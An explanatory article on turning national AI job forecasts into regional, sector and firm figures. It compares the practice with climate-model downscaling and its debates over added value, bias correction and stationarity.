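# Scaling down AI job forecasts to regions, sectors and firms

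## From a national forecast to a local number

A local AI job forecast is an estimate of how artificial intelligence will affect work in one state, metro area, county, industry or company. Most start from a larger forecast. Researchers first estimate how much of the work in each occupation AI could do, or how many jobs it could remove from a whole country. A state agency, university or think tank then combines that estimate with local employment data to get a figure for one place. This is similar to what climate scientists call downscaling, in which they use the output of a global model to estimate rainfall in a single river valley, and the term fits job forecasts as well.

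In late 2026, Washington State's Employment Security Department found that 874,600 jobs, about a quarter of the state's total, were in occupations exposed to AI. The share was 30% in Seattle-King County and 13% in both north-central and south-central Washington, according to The Seattle Focal's *State report* (2026). The department counts an occupation as exposed if large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could save significant time on at least half of its tasks. The job counts make these figures local. Emily Robertson, the regional economist who developed the brief, took the exposure measures from existing research and combined them with current labor market data, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Report details potential labor market impact of AI in Washington state* (2026).

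The 13% is a measure of potential, and the department warns against reading it as a forecast of layoffs. It does not show whether any employer in Yakima, in the south-central part of the state, has started to use the technology.

### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Much of the confusion about AI and jobs comes from mixing up three quantities.

A job's exposure is the extent to which AI could do its tasks or speed them up. In the best-known global estimate, the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations agency for work) and a Polish research institute found in 2025 that one job in four worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* adds that these jobs are most likely to change rather than be replaced. Only 3.3% of workers are at the highest exposure level, as Párraga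 Pérez (2025) notes in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. The share of exposed jobs varies with national income, from 11% of employment in poor countries to 34% in rich ones. The summary in Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* attributes this to the types of jobs in each group of countries. Regional maps of exposure apply the same idea to smaller places.

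Adoption is the actual use of AI by workers or firms, and estimates of it vary with who is surveyed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of American businesses using AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 18% of firms used AI in some business function around the start of that period. Those firms account for 32% of employment because large firms use AI more. Surveys of individuals give even higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites one in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025.

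Displacement is the loss of jobs, or of demand for workers, because AI does the work. Joseph Briggs, who leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs Research, expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. He assumes that full adoption of AI would raise labor productivity by 15%, and combines this with a historical elasticity, the rate at which past productivity gains from new technology have displaced workers. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) had quoted the bank's economists with a lower displacement figure, 6% to 7% of jobs, but the same 15% productivity gain. The bank had therefore changed how it converted productivity gains into displacement, or perhaps how it defined a displaced worker.

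These are gross figures. Briggs thinks new jobs will reabsorb the 15 million, and that unemployment will rise by less than one percentage point in any given year. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, speaking on the same podcast, expects net losses of no more than about 2% to 4% within five years. His number is smaller, but it is net of new jobs, so it is hard to compare with the gross figures. Anyone making a local forecast has to choose one of these national figures to start from.

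An occupation can be highly exposed to AI and still grow. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own ratings of occupations, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). TechInformed reports that 206 detailed occupations are in the highest of the four categories, including customer service representatives and web developers. The agency projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5% in customer service and rise by nearly 4% in web development.

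Neil Thompson, also of MIT, described to Goldman Sachs the steps between a capable AI system and a change in jobs. First, someone has to give the system all the information the task needs, which in a doctor's office soon includes private records. Then using the system has to be worth the cost, and Thompson's laboratory has found that in many cases it might not be. Even after adoption, employment can rise or fall. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and wages fell. There are now fewer proofreaders, but they earn more, because spell-checkers took over the least expert part of their work. For these reasons, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, treats estimates of how many tasks AI could automate as an upper bound on the disruption.

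### Why places and firms want their own figures

National forecasts are of limited use to many of the people who have to act on them. A community college cannot use a forecast that 9% of American workers must change jobs over a decade to decide whether to keep its bookkeeping course. In *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, Orrell and three coauthors (2025) argue that business leaders, workers, training institutions and governments all need local and timely data. They have in mind the automation and trade shocks of the early 2000s, which transformed whole communities, and they want tools that public agencies could use to allocate money for education and training. Local job figures already have an audience. The Washington Employment Security Department, in *Employment Security releases updated employment projection*, describes its ordinary job projections, which long predate the worry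 about AI, as a service to job seekers, policymakers, educators and training providers.

Employers have a similar interest. *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked* (Sellers, 2026) gives personnel managers exposure scores for 386 metros to use in workforce planning. The research arm of the job site Indeed calculated the scores. The Washington State Office of Financial Management assessed exposure at a single large employer, the state government, with a staff survey and a list of the occupations that score highest and lowest. For political analysis, Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* combines data on where exposed workers live and how they vote.

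The most ambitious American attempt so far comes from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University's Fletcher School. Its *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* goes beyond exposure to estimate what its researchers call vulnerability, the likelihood that exposure leads to job loss. They estimate that 9.3 million US jobs are at risk within two to five years. They include local detail largely because they expect many of the remedies will have to be local. The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* lists rankings for 784 occupations and 530 metropolitan and non-metropolitan areas. The San Jose metro area ranks highest, with 9.9% of its jobs at risk.

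The decimal place in the local figures may suggest more precision than the forecast has. The national total could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 19.5 million, depending on how fast firms adopt AI, and dividing it among 530 areas does not reduce that uncertainty.

### The data and the recipe

American forecasters have unusually good official data about jobs in O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. A rater can go through the entry for paralegals, for example, and judge task by task what AI could do. The first exposure studies combined these task descriptions with expert assessments, according to *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026). O*NET has one entry per occupation for the whole country, so paralegals in Manhattan and rural Nebraska share the same entry.

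The local data come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a government survey of employment and wages by occupation, published for the nation, states and metros. A forecaster can use it to find a place's job mix, which is each occupation's share of employment there. OEWS has no figures for single counties or named firms. Researchers who want smaller areas often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. A commuting zone is closer to a real labor market than a county is, because a plant closure in one county also puts people in the next county out of work.

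The usual method is to give each occupation a single score and average the scores, weighting each by the occupation's share of local jobs.

National judgments about AI also reach the states through official projections. The federal agency studies which industries and occupations AI is likely to change and builds the findings into its national projections. Oregon then uses that research in its own ten-year projections, as Cunningham (2026) explains in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

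### The argument for local figures

People who publish local figures seldom spell out why anyone should believe them. Written out in full, the argument has six premises.

1. **The scores capture what AI does to work.** Somebody has rated each occupation, whether by expert judgment, with the help of a language model or from records of chatbot use, and the rating has to correspond to something that happens in actual jobs. The think tank behind Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* calls the scores conjecture, since nobody can yet check them against evidence.

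2. **The data show the local job mix well enough.** This is most plausible for a large metro. For a rural county or a single company, an outside forecaster usually has to estimate the mix before applying any scores to it.

3. **An occupation is the same work everywhere.** An office clerk at a Seattle software company and an office clerk at a Yakima fruit packer get the same score, so the recipe is only right if AI could do about the same share of both jobs.

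4. **Workers and firms take up AI alike everywhere.** Exposure has no effect on a job until someone uses the technology. In late June 2026, by the figures in the Washington brief, 23.7% of the state's businesses used AI, against 20.6% nationally. The gap between industries was far wider, with 43.5% in the information sector and 5.6% in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting. A forecaster can drop this premise by using local adoption rates instead, provided that somebody has measured them.

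5. **The link from AI to jobs, drawn from past data, will hold.** Briggs's elasticity comes from earlier technologies. The official projections rest on a similar assumption, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* states openly: the method projects historical relationships forward, so "the future is assumed to behave comparably to the past." The agency thinks this has generally served it well, partly because employers take time to work new technology into their business. It also concedes that recent AI raises the prospect of faster technological progress than in the past.

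6. **A forecaster can treat places one by one.** Suppose an insurer in Hartford automates its claims department. Some of the people it lays off may move to Boston, and if premiums fall, customers in Ohio have more to spend at home. The calculation for Hartford contains none of this, and neither does the one for Ohio. The same problem arises with the new jobs that Briggs expects to reabsorb 15 million workers, because a national estimate gives no indication of where those jobs will be.

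A reader can learn something from the local figure that they could not learn from the national figure and the known facts about the place.

A plain map of exposure, like Washington's, depends only on premises 1 to 3, which are that the scores are good, the count of local jobs is good, and occupations are alike from place to place. It doesn't depend on the other three because it doesn't show who uses AI or who loses work. A forecast of local job losses, like the one for San Jose, depends on all six.

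Even if Washington's regional figures are exactly right, they are worth having only if they improve on what an informed person would have guessed and on using the statewide 25% everywhere. Someone who knows that Seattle is full of software companies and that Yakima grows apples could have ranked the two regions correctly without any scores. Climate scientists have the same problem with their regional models. They use the term "added value" for how much closer a local figure comes to what actually happened than the coarse one does.

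## What "added value" means in climate downscaling

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates temperature, wind and moisture for each cell. The cells are typically 100 to 200 km across (Lloyd, Bukovsky and Mearns, 2020, *An analysis of the disagreement about added value by regional climate models*), so a single rainfall figure can cover both a mountain range and the desert behind it. Smaller cells would help, but computing power is short because global models also have to include oceans, sea ice and the carbon cycle, and scientists need many very long runs (Di Luca, de Elía and Laprise, 2015, *Challenges in the Quest for Added Value of Regional Climate Dynamical Downscaling*). A water manager who needs a rainfall figure for one valley has to get it some other way.

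### Two ways to get local detail

In dynamical downscaling, scientists first run a global model and save its winds, temperatures, water vapor, air pressure and sea surface temperatures every few hours. They then interpolate these values onto the edges of a second model that covers only one region, with cells of 2 to 50 km. Inside those edges, the regional model calculates the weather itself, using a much more detailed map of mountains, coasts and lakes. If the regional model works well, a storm that enters from the global run drops its rain on the correct side of the mountains.

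Information normally passes only from the global model to the regional one. Some modelers also use nudging, which pulls values in the interior of the region toward the global model's values during the run. This keeps the regional model from drifting away from the global model's large-scale weather, but it also limits how much the regional model can correct that weather.

Statistical downscaling needs far less computing. A scientist might take forty years of thermometer readings from a valley, together with the average temperature of the surrounding region in the same years, and fit an equation that predicts the first from the second. The equation is the transfer function. A very simple one would be:

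local temperature = a + b × regional temperature

The scientist estimates a and b from past data, then enters the global model's regional temperature for 2060 to get a figure for the valley in that year. This relies on stationarity, the assumption that the fitted relation will still hold in a different climate.

The usual method for producing local AI job figures is closer to statistical downscaling, since it also uses a fixed rule to turn a coarse quantity into a local one. But climate scientists fit their rule to decades of local records, while a forecaster who averages exposure scores over a county's job mix usually hasn't fitted anything to past outcomes there.

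### Four types of downscaling

The reliability of a downscaled figure depends a lot on how much observational data goes into it. *The added value to global model projections of climate change* (Racherla, Shindell and Faluvegi, 2012) uses a scheme from 2005 that sorts dynamical downscaling into four types.

| Type | Typical use | What feeds the regional model | What still comes from observation |
|---|---|---|---|
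| 1 | Weather forecast for the next few days | Global weather forecast | The weather at the start of the run |
| 2 | Reconstruction of past regional climate | Reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a model | Conditions at the region's edges throughout the run |
| 3 | Seasonal forecast | Global model of the atmosphere alone | Sea surface temperatures |
| 4 | Projection decades ahead | Global model of atmosphere and ocean together | No weather or ocean conditions |

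Today's measured weather largely determines a forecast for tomorrow, but the influence of the starting conditions fades over a longer run. A type 2 run makes up for this with real conditions at the edges, and a type 3 run at least has the real state of the sea. In type 4, the models calculate all of that, and scientists supply only inputs such as the terrain and a greenhouse gas emissions scenario.

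Planners mostly use type 4, while much of the evidence that downscaling works comes from type 2. Racherla and colleagues point out that NARCCAP, a large North American downscaling project, evaluated its regional models with reanalysis data and then used them for projections. Mearns and colleagues, who are among the project's scientists, agree in their *Reply* to comments on the project that skill with reanalysis data is generally an upper bound on skill with a global model's output.

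The equivalent of a type 2 test for jobs would be to give a local model the true national job losses from a past period and check whether it puts them in the right places. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that anybody can forecast the national losses. A forecast of AI's effect on employment in San Jose over the next few years is much more like type 4.

### Measuring added value

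The basic measure compares two errors. In their 2015 review, Di Luca and colleagues subtract the error of the regional model from the error of the data that feed it. Dividing by the coarse error gives the gain as a share of the error there was to begin with:

added value = (error of coarse forecast − error of downscaled forecast) / error of coarse forecast

A perfect local figure scores 1. A score of 0 means the downscaling made no difference, and a negative score means it made things worse.

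Suppose a mountain town has an average temperature of 6°C. The global model gives 12°C for the cell that contains the town, and a regional model gives 7.5°C. The errors are 6 and 1.5 degrees, so the added value is (6 − 1.5) / 6, or 0.75.

Most of that gain comes from accounting for the town's height. Air cools by about 6.5°C per kilometer of height. If the town sits 600 meters above the average height of its grid cell, a simple correction subtracts 3.9°C from 12°C and gives 8.1°C, which is off by 2.1 degrees. Measured against this baseline, the regional model's added value is only (2.1 − 1.5) / 2.1, or about 0.29.

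Something similar happens with real data. Di Luca, Argüeso and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the overall added value of dynamical downscaling*, compared regional simulations of southeast Australia with observed temperatures and rainfall from 1990 to 2009. They varied the season, terrain, model setup and type of statistic, giving 2,592 comparisons for each of two measures of error. The regional models beat the coarse data in 72% of cases on squared error and in 85% on spatial pattern. Their score divides by the sum of both errors, so the town above would get 0.6 instead of 0.75. They then found that correcting the coarse temperatures for height could supply about half of the overall improvement in spatial patterns. For minimum temperatures in mountainous terrain, interpolation and the height correction together removed 80% of the regional models' advantage on spatial pattern.

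The gains also depend on the variable and the location. *Regional Climate Models Add Value to Global Model Data* (Feser, Rockel and colleagues, 2011) reviews comparisons that mostly used reanalysis data. For wind speed near the surface, a regional model improved on the global data along complicated coastlines, such as the English Channel's, but did worse over much of the open North Atlantic, where there is no terrain detail to add. For medium-sized patterns in summer temperature, the global data had a correlation of 0.36 with the German weather service's regional analysis, and a nudged regional model raised it by 0.30. For air pressure, which varies smoothly over long distances, the same model made the overall pattern slightly worse.

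So it is hard to say whether regional models add value in general. Even for rainfall alone, the regional models in the Australian study improved the spatial distribution but made the amounts slightly less accurate on average.

### The dispute over future change

A model that gets today's climate right can still get the change wrong. Suppose the mountain town warmed by 1.0°C between two decades, while the global model gives a warming of 0.6°C and the regional model 0.5°C. The regional model's error is 0.5°C, compared with 0.4°C for the global model, so its added value is −0.25, although it scored 0.75 on the town's average temperature. The height correction has zero added value because it lowers the temperature by 3.9°C in both decades, which leaves the warming at 0.6°C.

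This is why Di Luca and colleagues expect less added value in projections of change than in descriptions of the climate. Mountains and coastlines stay where they are, so much of the detail they provide cancels out when scientists subtract one period's climate from another's. Rasmus Benestad draws the same distinction in *Do regional climate models add value compared to global models?* (2016), his account of a conference on regional climate. He came away with a mixed message and wondered why so much effort had not produced more useful information.

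Some climate scientists doubt that type 4 downscaling adds any accuracy. According to Di Luca and colleagues, Roger Pielke Sr. and several coauthors argue that success with reanalysis data does not guarantee success with projections, because the regional model takes in the global model's errors. If the global model has the Pacific storm track too far north, the regional model gets the wrong storms at its edges and cannot move the track. On this view, a planner would do just as well to interpolate the global figures onto a detailed map. Di Luca and colleagues reply that a finer grid clearly helps with processes that depend on local terrain, such as mountain snowmelt, perhaps even when the global model is biased.

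Racherla and colleagues tested this on a change that had already happened. They simulated 1968–1978 and 1995–2005 with a NASA global model and downscaled both periods to a 45 km grid over the continental United States. They compared the simulated change between the two periods with the observed change, in 11 regions and four seasons. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match to the observed pattern.

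| Simulation | Temperature change | Precipitation change |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Regional model, nudged | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Regional model, not nudged | −0.09 | −0.42 |

Nudging produced a modest gain, and without it the regional model made both patterns worse. Even the best correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation in observed warming. They also found almost no relation between how well a model reproduced a region's climate in either decade and how well it reproduced the change. They concluded that the skill of the global model matters most and that improving global models should be the highest priority.

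The study used one global model and one regional model, with a single run of each setup. This was René Laprise's main objection in his 2014 *Comment* on the paper. Temperatures in any two decades differ partly by chance, as do temperatures in any two runs of a model. If the real change was small compared with these chance variations, a single run could miss it even if the model was good.

In *Reply to comment by Laprise*, Shindell, Racherla and Milly estimated how much temperatures in the 11 regions vary by chance between periods as far apart as their two decades. They used long runs of seven global models with no external cause of climate change. The observed warming was larger than chance would explain in 28 of the 44 combinations of region and season, including every region in winter. Limiting the original comparison to these cases made little difference to the result, so chance is probably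 not the main reason for the poor match on temperature. They did not have the resources to repeat the check for precipitation, so Laprise's objection still has some merit there.

Laprise also thought they had looked for the gain in the wrong place. Regional models are meant to add features that a coarse grid cannot represent, such as storms, narrow valleys and detailed coastlines. He argued that these models improve rainfall extremes more than averages. Giorgi and Coppola (2014), in *On the added value of regional climate modeling*, likewise advise against looking for added value in regional averages.

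Shindell and colleagues answered that the evidence on extremes concerned the present climate, not changes in it. They added that past trends in extremes may be too small to distinguish from chance, in which case nobody could check a model against them. Laprise and colleagues concede much of this in their 2015 review. They write that chance variation is greatest at small scales and in extremes, which is where they expect regional models to do best. The gain may well be real, but it is hardest to demonstrate in those cases.

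### Different questions and different kinds of value

Lloyd and colleagues think the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Racherla's group asked whether a regional model improves large-scale measures of climate change. Regional modelers usually ask whether it improves the average climate and extremes of a historical period, or helps them understand local processes. A model can fail the first test and pass the others. Two of the three authors are regional modelers, and they openly discuss what is at stake, including competition with global modelers for research money.

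Their first example is snow in the Rocky Mountains and the High Sierra. A global model represents mountains only coarsely, so it puts snow in the wrong places. Snow reflects sunlight, and when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat and warms further. A model with misplaced snow also misplaces this extra warming, which makes its temperatures wrong over a wider area. A regional model with accurate terrain can correct this. Because the terrain affects the temperature change itself, the benefit doesn't cancel out as it did with the height correction.

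The snow example also fits a rule of thumb from Hall's *Projecting regional change* that downscaled signals caused by warming are more credible than those caused by changes in atmospheric circulation. It is easier to work out what two degrees of warming will do to a known mountainside than to predict where storms will go.

The second example, the Southern Great Plains of the United States, has no mountains. The global models could not reproduce how rainfall changes there from west to east, and the regional models did better. The regional models project that the wet spring season will end earlier and late summer will be drier. Bukovsky and her coauthors judged these projections more credible than the global ones because the regional models matched the past better and the mechanism made physical sense. Those are reasonable grounds for judging a projection when nobody can observe the outcome,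 but they are weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

Even in this study, one global simulation was so flawed that the researchers considered none of the regional results based on it credible. Bukovsky calls this kind of failure "useless added value", meaning that the regional model gets the local detail right but larger errors from the global model outweigh it. During the summer monsoon in the southwest of North America, for example, a regional model may correctly simulate the wind over the Gulf of California, which a coarser model cannot do because its grid doesn't show the gulf. But if the global model supplies the wrong large-scale conditions, the regional model may still produce no monsoon rain, and the correct wind is then no use to a farmer.

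Local job forecasts can fail in the same way. If a national forecast overstates the share of bookkeepers who will lose their jobs by a factor of three, the forecast of bookkeeper job losses in San Jose will also be three times too high, even if the forecaster knows exactly how many bookkeepers work there. The ranking of metros by job losses may still be right if the national forecast is wrong by the same factor for every occupation, but it may be wrong if the forecast overstates losses among bookkeepers and understates them among programmers.

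Lloyd and colleagues also separate several kinds of value that people run together when they say a model "adds value":

- **Epistemic value** is about knowledge. It includes accuracy, consistency and support from evidence, and the added-value formula measures one part of it.
- **Representational value** depends on whether a model depicts the things its users care about. A global model may do well on the average temperature of the eastern United States and have nothing useful on hourly rainfall in a storm.
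- **Pragmatic value** is usefulness in practice, for instance in explaining what causes a flood or helping a town prepare for one.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, has also mixed these two meanings. Lloyd and colleagues note that its 2013 report first defines added value as getting closer to observations, then describes regional models as complementing global ones by supplying finer detail. They think both definitions are useful.

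Their distinction explains much of the disagreement, but it does not remove the original doubt. An engineer deciding how large to build a reservoir needs to know how rainfall will change, so it matters a great deal whether downscaling makes the projected change more accurate. A regional model's skill at simulating present storms is only indirect evidence of that. Researchers can test methods without waiting for the future, for example with perfect-model tests, in which a detailed simulation stands in for reality.

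The purpose matters for jobs too, because an exposure map can be useful without predicting anything, but a forecast of local job losses needs to be accurate. Lloyd and colleagues warn of "the seduction of (spatial) resolution": a detailed map looks more like the place where its readers live, which makes it easier to use but not necessarily more accurate.

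## How climate downscaling fails, and which failures carry over

Some of the clearest failures in climate downscaling involve bias correction, a very common form of statistical downscaling. A bias is a systematic error, such as a global model running 3°C too cold in one valley. To correct it, a scientist compares the model's output for past decades with observations, works out an adjustment, and applies it to the model's output for the future.

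Quantile mapping, a popular version, adjusts each day by an amount that depends on how unusual the day is. If the hottest 1% of July days start at 31°C in the global model and at 35°C on the local thermometer, the method replaces 31°C with 35°C. It matches every other percentile in the same way. The corrected past then has the right number of cool, warm and hot days, which can make the method look better than it is.

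### When the future is outside the range of the past

Every statistical method relies on stationarity, which nobody can test directly without observations from the future. Scientists usually cross-validate instead, fitting the method to some past years and testing it on others. This is useful, but past decades are much more like each other than like the 2090s.

A perfect-model test uses a simulated world whose future the scientists already have. The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government climate laboratory in Princeton, describes its version in *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling*:

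1. Take the output of a global model with an unusually fine grid of about 25 km, and treat it as if it were observed weather.
2. Smooth this output onto a 200 km grid, to imitate an ordinary global model.
3. Fit a downscaling method to the fine and coarse versions of recent decades.
4. Apply the method to the coarse version of the late 21st century, and compare the result with the fine version.

Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018) report one such test in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*. A downscaling method reduced the error in temperature by about 50% for the past but only 30% to 40% for the future, so its added value fell from about 0.5 to between 0.3 and 0.4. The method was still worth using, but checking it against past data alone would have overstated its benefit.

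Errors were much larger than average in some places. At Sixmile Bend in southern Florida, the 25 km cell is entirely on land, but the 200 km cell is partly over the ocean. Water warms slowly, so July afternoons in the large cell are several degrees too cool and vary too little from day to day. Quantile mapping removed nearly all of this bias for 1979–2008, but it made the temperatures for 2086–2095 too warm.

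The cause was a minor rule for values outside the historical range. By the end of the century, July temperatures at Sixmile Bend are about 5°C higher, and most of the large cell's values exceed its historical maximum. The method has no percentile to match them with, so it adds the adjustment for the hottest historical day to all of them.

A simplified example shows how this reverses the bias. Suppose July days in the large cell ranged evenly from 28 to 32°C in the past, and the right adjustment rose from 0 on the coolest days to +4°C on the hottest. If every day then warms by 5°C, the right adjustment rises from 0 at 33°C to +4°C at 37°C. But all of these days are hotter than 32°C, so the method adds 4°C to every one, and a 33°C day becomes a 37°C day. The uncorrected temperatures would have been 2°C too low on average, and the corrected ones are 2°C too high.

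Lanzante and colleagues also tried a version that works with anomalies, meaning differences from the normal temperature for that time of year in the same period. A day that is 2°C hotter than usual in the 2090s then counts the same as one that was 2°C hotter than usual in the 1990s, so far fewer values fall outside the old range. This solved the problem in Florida, but near Carbondale, in the mountains of Colorado, the ordinary version did far better. The table shows both versions' skill scores, where higher is better.

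| Place and month | Version | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixmile Bend, July | Ordinary | 42.8 | 5.1 |
| Sixmile Bend, July | Anomaly | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Carbondale, May | Ordinary | 29.0 | 71.2 |
| Carbondale, May | Anomaly | 21.8 | 24.7 |

The difference at Carbondale comes from snow. In the past, Carbondale had snow on the ground on some May days, and on those days it was often around 10°C colder than the large cell, which also covers lower ground without snow. On snow-free days the two were about the same temperature. By the 2090s the May snow is gone, so little correction is needed. The ordinary version gets this roughly right because the warmest May days of the past were mostly snow-free. The anomaly version treats a typical May day in the 2090s like a typical May day in the past, which often had snow, and so makes Carbondale much too cold.

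At each location, the two versions had fairly similar scores on historical data, so nobody could have used that data to tell which version to choose where.

Stationarity can fail even when future values stay within the old range. *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations* (Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a place where 25°C days are now rare and sunny. In a warmer climate, a 25°C day might be overcast and rainy, but quantile mapping would still apply the correction derived from sunny days. Briggs's elasticity for job losses carries a similar risk, because AI may replace different kinds of work than earlier technologies did.

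### Errors from the global model

Bias correction can make a model's rainfall match observations everywhere and still leave its storms in the wrong place. Maraun and colleagues showed this with FGOALS-g2, a global model whose Atlantic storm track is too far south. Its heaviest winter rain in western Europe falls about 20 degrees of latitude too far south, roughly the distance from Edinburgh to Gibraltar. They multiplied the simulated rainfall by correction factors that reduced it in southern Europe and increased it in central and northern Europe, and the present-day rainfall then matched the observed average.

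In the model's future, the storm track moves north. In the corrected version, the rain moves south.

For example, suppose the heaviest rain falls at 55°N in reality but at 35°N in the model. When the model's storms move slightly north, rainfall increases at 40°N. The correction preserves the percentage change at each latitude, so 40°N also gets wetter on the corrected map. But 40°N is on the southern side of the corrected map's rainy belt, so the belt seems to be spreading south. If the real storms moved north, 40°N would probably get drier.

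The same correction worked properly on MPI-ESM-MR, a global model that places storms nearly correctly, and the northward shift remained after correction. Pielke's objection that regional models inherit the global model's errors therefore also applies to statistical correction.

Repairing the global model's output first is difficult. Scientists can correct its winds and temperatures before running a regional model, but the storms will still have formed in the wrong place and will move through surroundings that don't fit them. Another proposal is to shift the whole weather pattern to its correct position, but a storm track's position depends on the model's mountains, coastlines and sea temperatures, which stay where they were. Maraun and colleagues recommend excluding models with badly misplaced storms before downscaling begins.

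### Missing local variation

Maraun (2013), in *Bias Correction, Quantile Mapping, and Downscaling*, used quantile mapping to turn daily rainfall in one 25 km cell of a regional climate model into separate series for 20 rain gauges. The cell was in the Harz Mountains of Germany, and the data ran from 1961 to 2000. Each gauge got the right mix of dry days, light rain and heavy rain. But all 20 series rose and fell together because they came from the same daily number.

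The gauge at Stiege, on a hill, usually collects more rain than the one at Thale, in a valley. Thale gets more on some days, but never in the corrected data. Real downpours also tend to hit only part of the area, while corrected downpours hit every gauge at once.

This matters for estimating floods. Suppose two gauges each record 50 mm on their own wettest day and 10 mm on the other's, so the area average on both days is 30 mm. Quantile mapping would put both wettest days on the same date, giving an average of 50 mm. The effect in the Harz Mountains was smaller, but quantile mapping still made the most extreme rainfall across the whole area roughly 30% too high. It also produced too many days when the whole area was dry.

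Maraun calls this problem inflation. Rainfall at a single gauge varies more than the average over a 25 km cell, and the method makes up the difference by stretching the cell's highs and lows. This adds no information about where in the cell the rain fell.

Quantile mapping can also distort trends. At Thale, the most extreme winter downpours in the simulation came early in the period, and quantile mapping increased them by about 80%. It increased the smaller ones toward the end by only about 30%, so the simulated decline in downpours became steeper. As a remedy, he proposes adding random local variation. The simulated gauges then differ from each other about as much as real ones do, though nobody can predict which will be wetter on a given day.

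Temperature varies more smoothly than rain, so inflation is usually less of a problem for it, but a corrected global model can still miss important local weather. Fresno, in California's Central Valley, is about 90 m above sea level, and Three Rivers, 70 km away, is at about 400 m. Fresno is usually warmer, but on about 7% of spring days from 1981 to 2000 the valley was colder than the higher ground, which meteorologists call a temperature inversion. Maraun and colleagues corrected a global model for both places and got the right average difference of 2°C. But the difference was almost the same every day, so the corrected data had no inversions.

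An exposure map is also too uniform, because two towns with the same job mix get the same figure even if their employers are doing very different things.

### A test that nonsense can pass

Maraun and colleagues showed that cross-validation can make a meaningless correction look sound. They took daily temperatures from a patch of the Southern Ocean, on the opposite side of the globe from central Europe, and used quantile mapping to convert them into European winter rainfall. They fitted the method to 1961–1980 and tested it on 1981–2000. The result was a reasonable-looking map of both average and heavy rainfall.

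Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, explain this with some simple algebra. Let x₁ be the simulated average in the years used for fitting, and y₁ the observed average. The bias is the difference between them:

bias = x₁ − y₁

In the test years, the simulated and observed averages are x₂ and y₂. After the scientist subtracts the bias from the simulation, the error that remains is:

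remaining error = (x₂ − bias) − y₂ = (x₂ − x₁) − (y₂ − y₁)

This is just the simulated change minus the observed change. If the two changes happen to be similar, the correction passes, even if the simulated quantity is unrelated to the observed one. Over a few decades, the difference between the two changes is mostly chance, because a climate simulation has its own random sequence of wet and dry years.

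Chance can also make a sensible correction fail. Maraun and Widmann took summer rainfall from a single global model, used 1956–1980 for fitting and 1981–2005 for testing, and found an example of every combination:

| Simulated rainfall from | Observed rainfall from | Sensible? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | The same area | Yes | Yes |
| Bodø, Norway | The same area | Yes | No |
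| Maputo area, Mozambique | Norwegian–Finnish border | No | Yes |
| Amazon delta, Brazil | Northern Portugal | No | No |

Around Bodø, observed rainfall decreased while simulated rainfall increased. The study attributes the decrease to natural variability, which would mean the correction failed by chance.

This criticism applies to simulations that run independently of real weather. Cross-validation is a good test of weather forecasts because the forecast and the observation are for the same day. It also works for downscaling with reanalysis data, which keeps the simulation synchronized with real events.

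For independent simulations, a better test is to check something the correction did not adjust, such as the length of dry spells. At Piura in Peru, extreme rain comes in clusters during El Niño, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm. Quantile mapping gave one global model the right amount of extreme rain there, but the clustering was still wrong. This error is visible in a plot of rainfall over time but not in a comparison of overall rainfall statistics.

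Checking only that county job forecasts add up to the national total would be equally uninformative, because forecasters produced the county figures by dividing up that total.

### Machine learning has the same problem

Many of the newest downscaling methods use machine learning. Benestad (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*, argues that these methods also depend on stationarity, because their training data do not represent a future climate. He cites a study that trained a system on 1980–2005 and tested it on 2006–2014. He would expect machine learning to outperform conventional methods on such a test because it has far more adjustable parameters, but he thinks the result is no evidence of how reliable it will be in a changed climate. Benestad works on conventional statistical downscaling, so he is not a neutral judge, and part of his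 complaint is that machine-learning papers use weak versions of the conventional methods for comparison.

The evidence mostly supports him on stationarity. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 machine-learning setups in the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. In this perfect-model test, the setups had to reproduce a regional model's daily rainfall and maximum temperature on a 10 km grid from atmospheric data on a 200 km grid. Setups trained only on 1961–1980 systematically underestimated future changes. Those also trained on simulated weather for 2080–2099 did considerably better, though their task was easier because their training data already included a much warmer climate.

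*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) reports a similar pattern for climate emulators, which are fast machine-learning substitutes for physical climate models. Across 336 trained models, errors grew as the test conditions moved further from the training data. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), it is still unclear how much climate data a system needs to extrapolate reliably.

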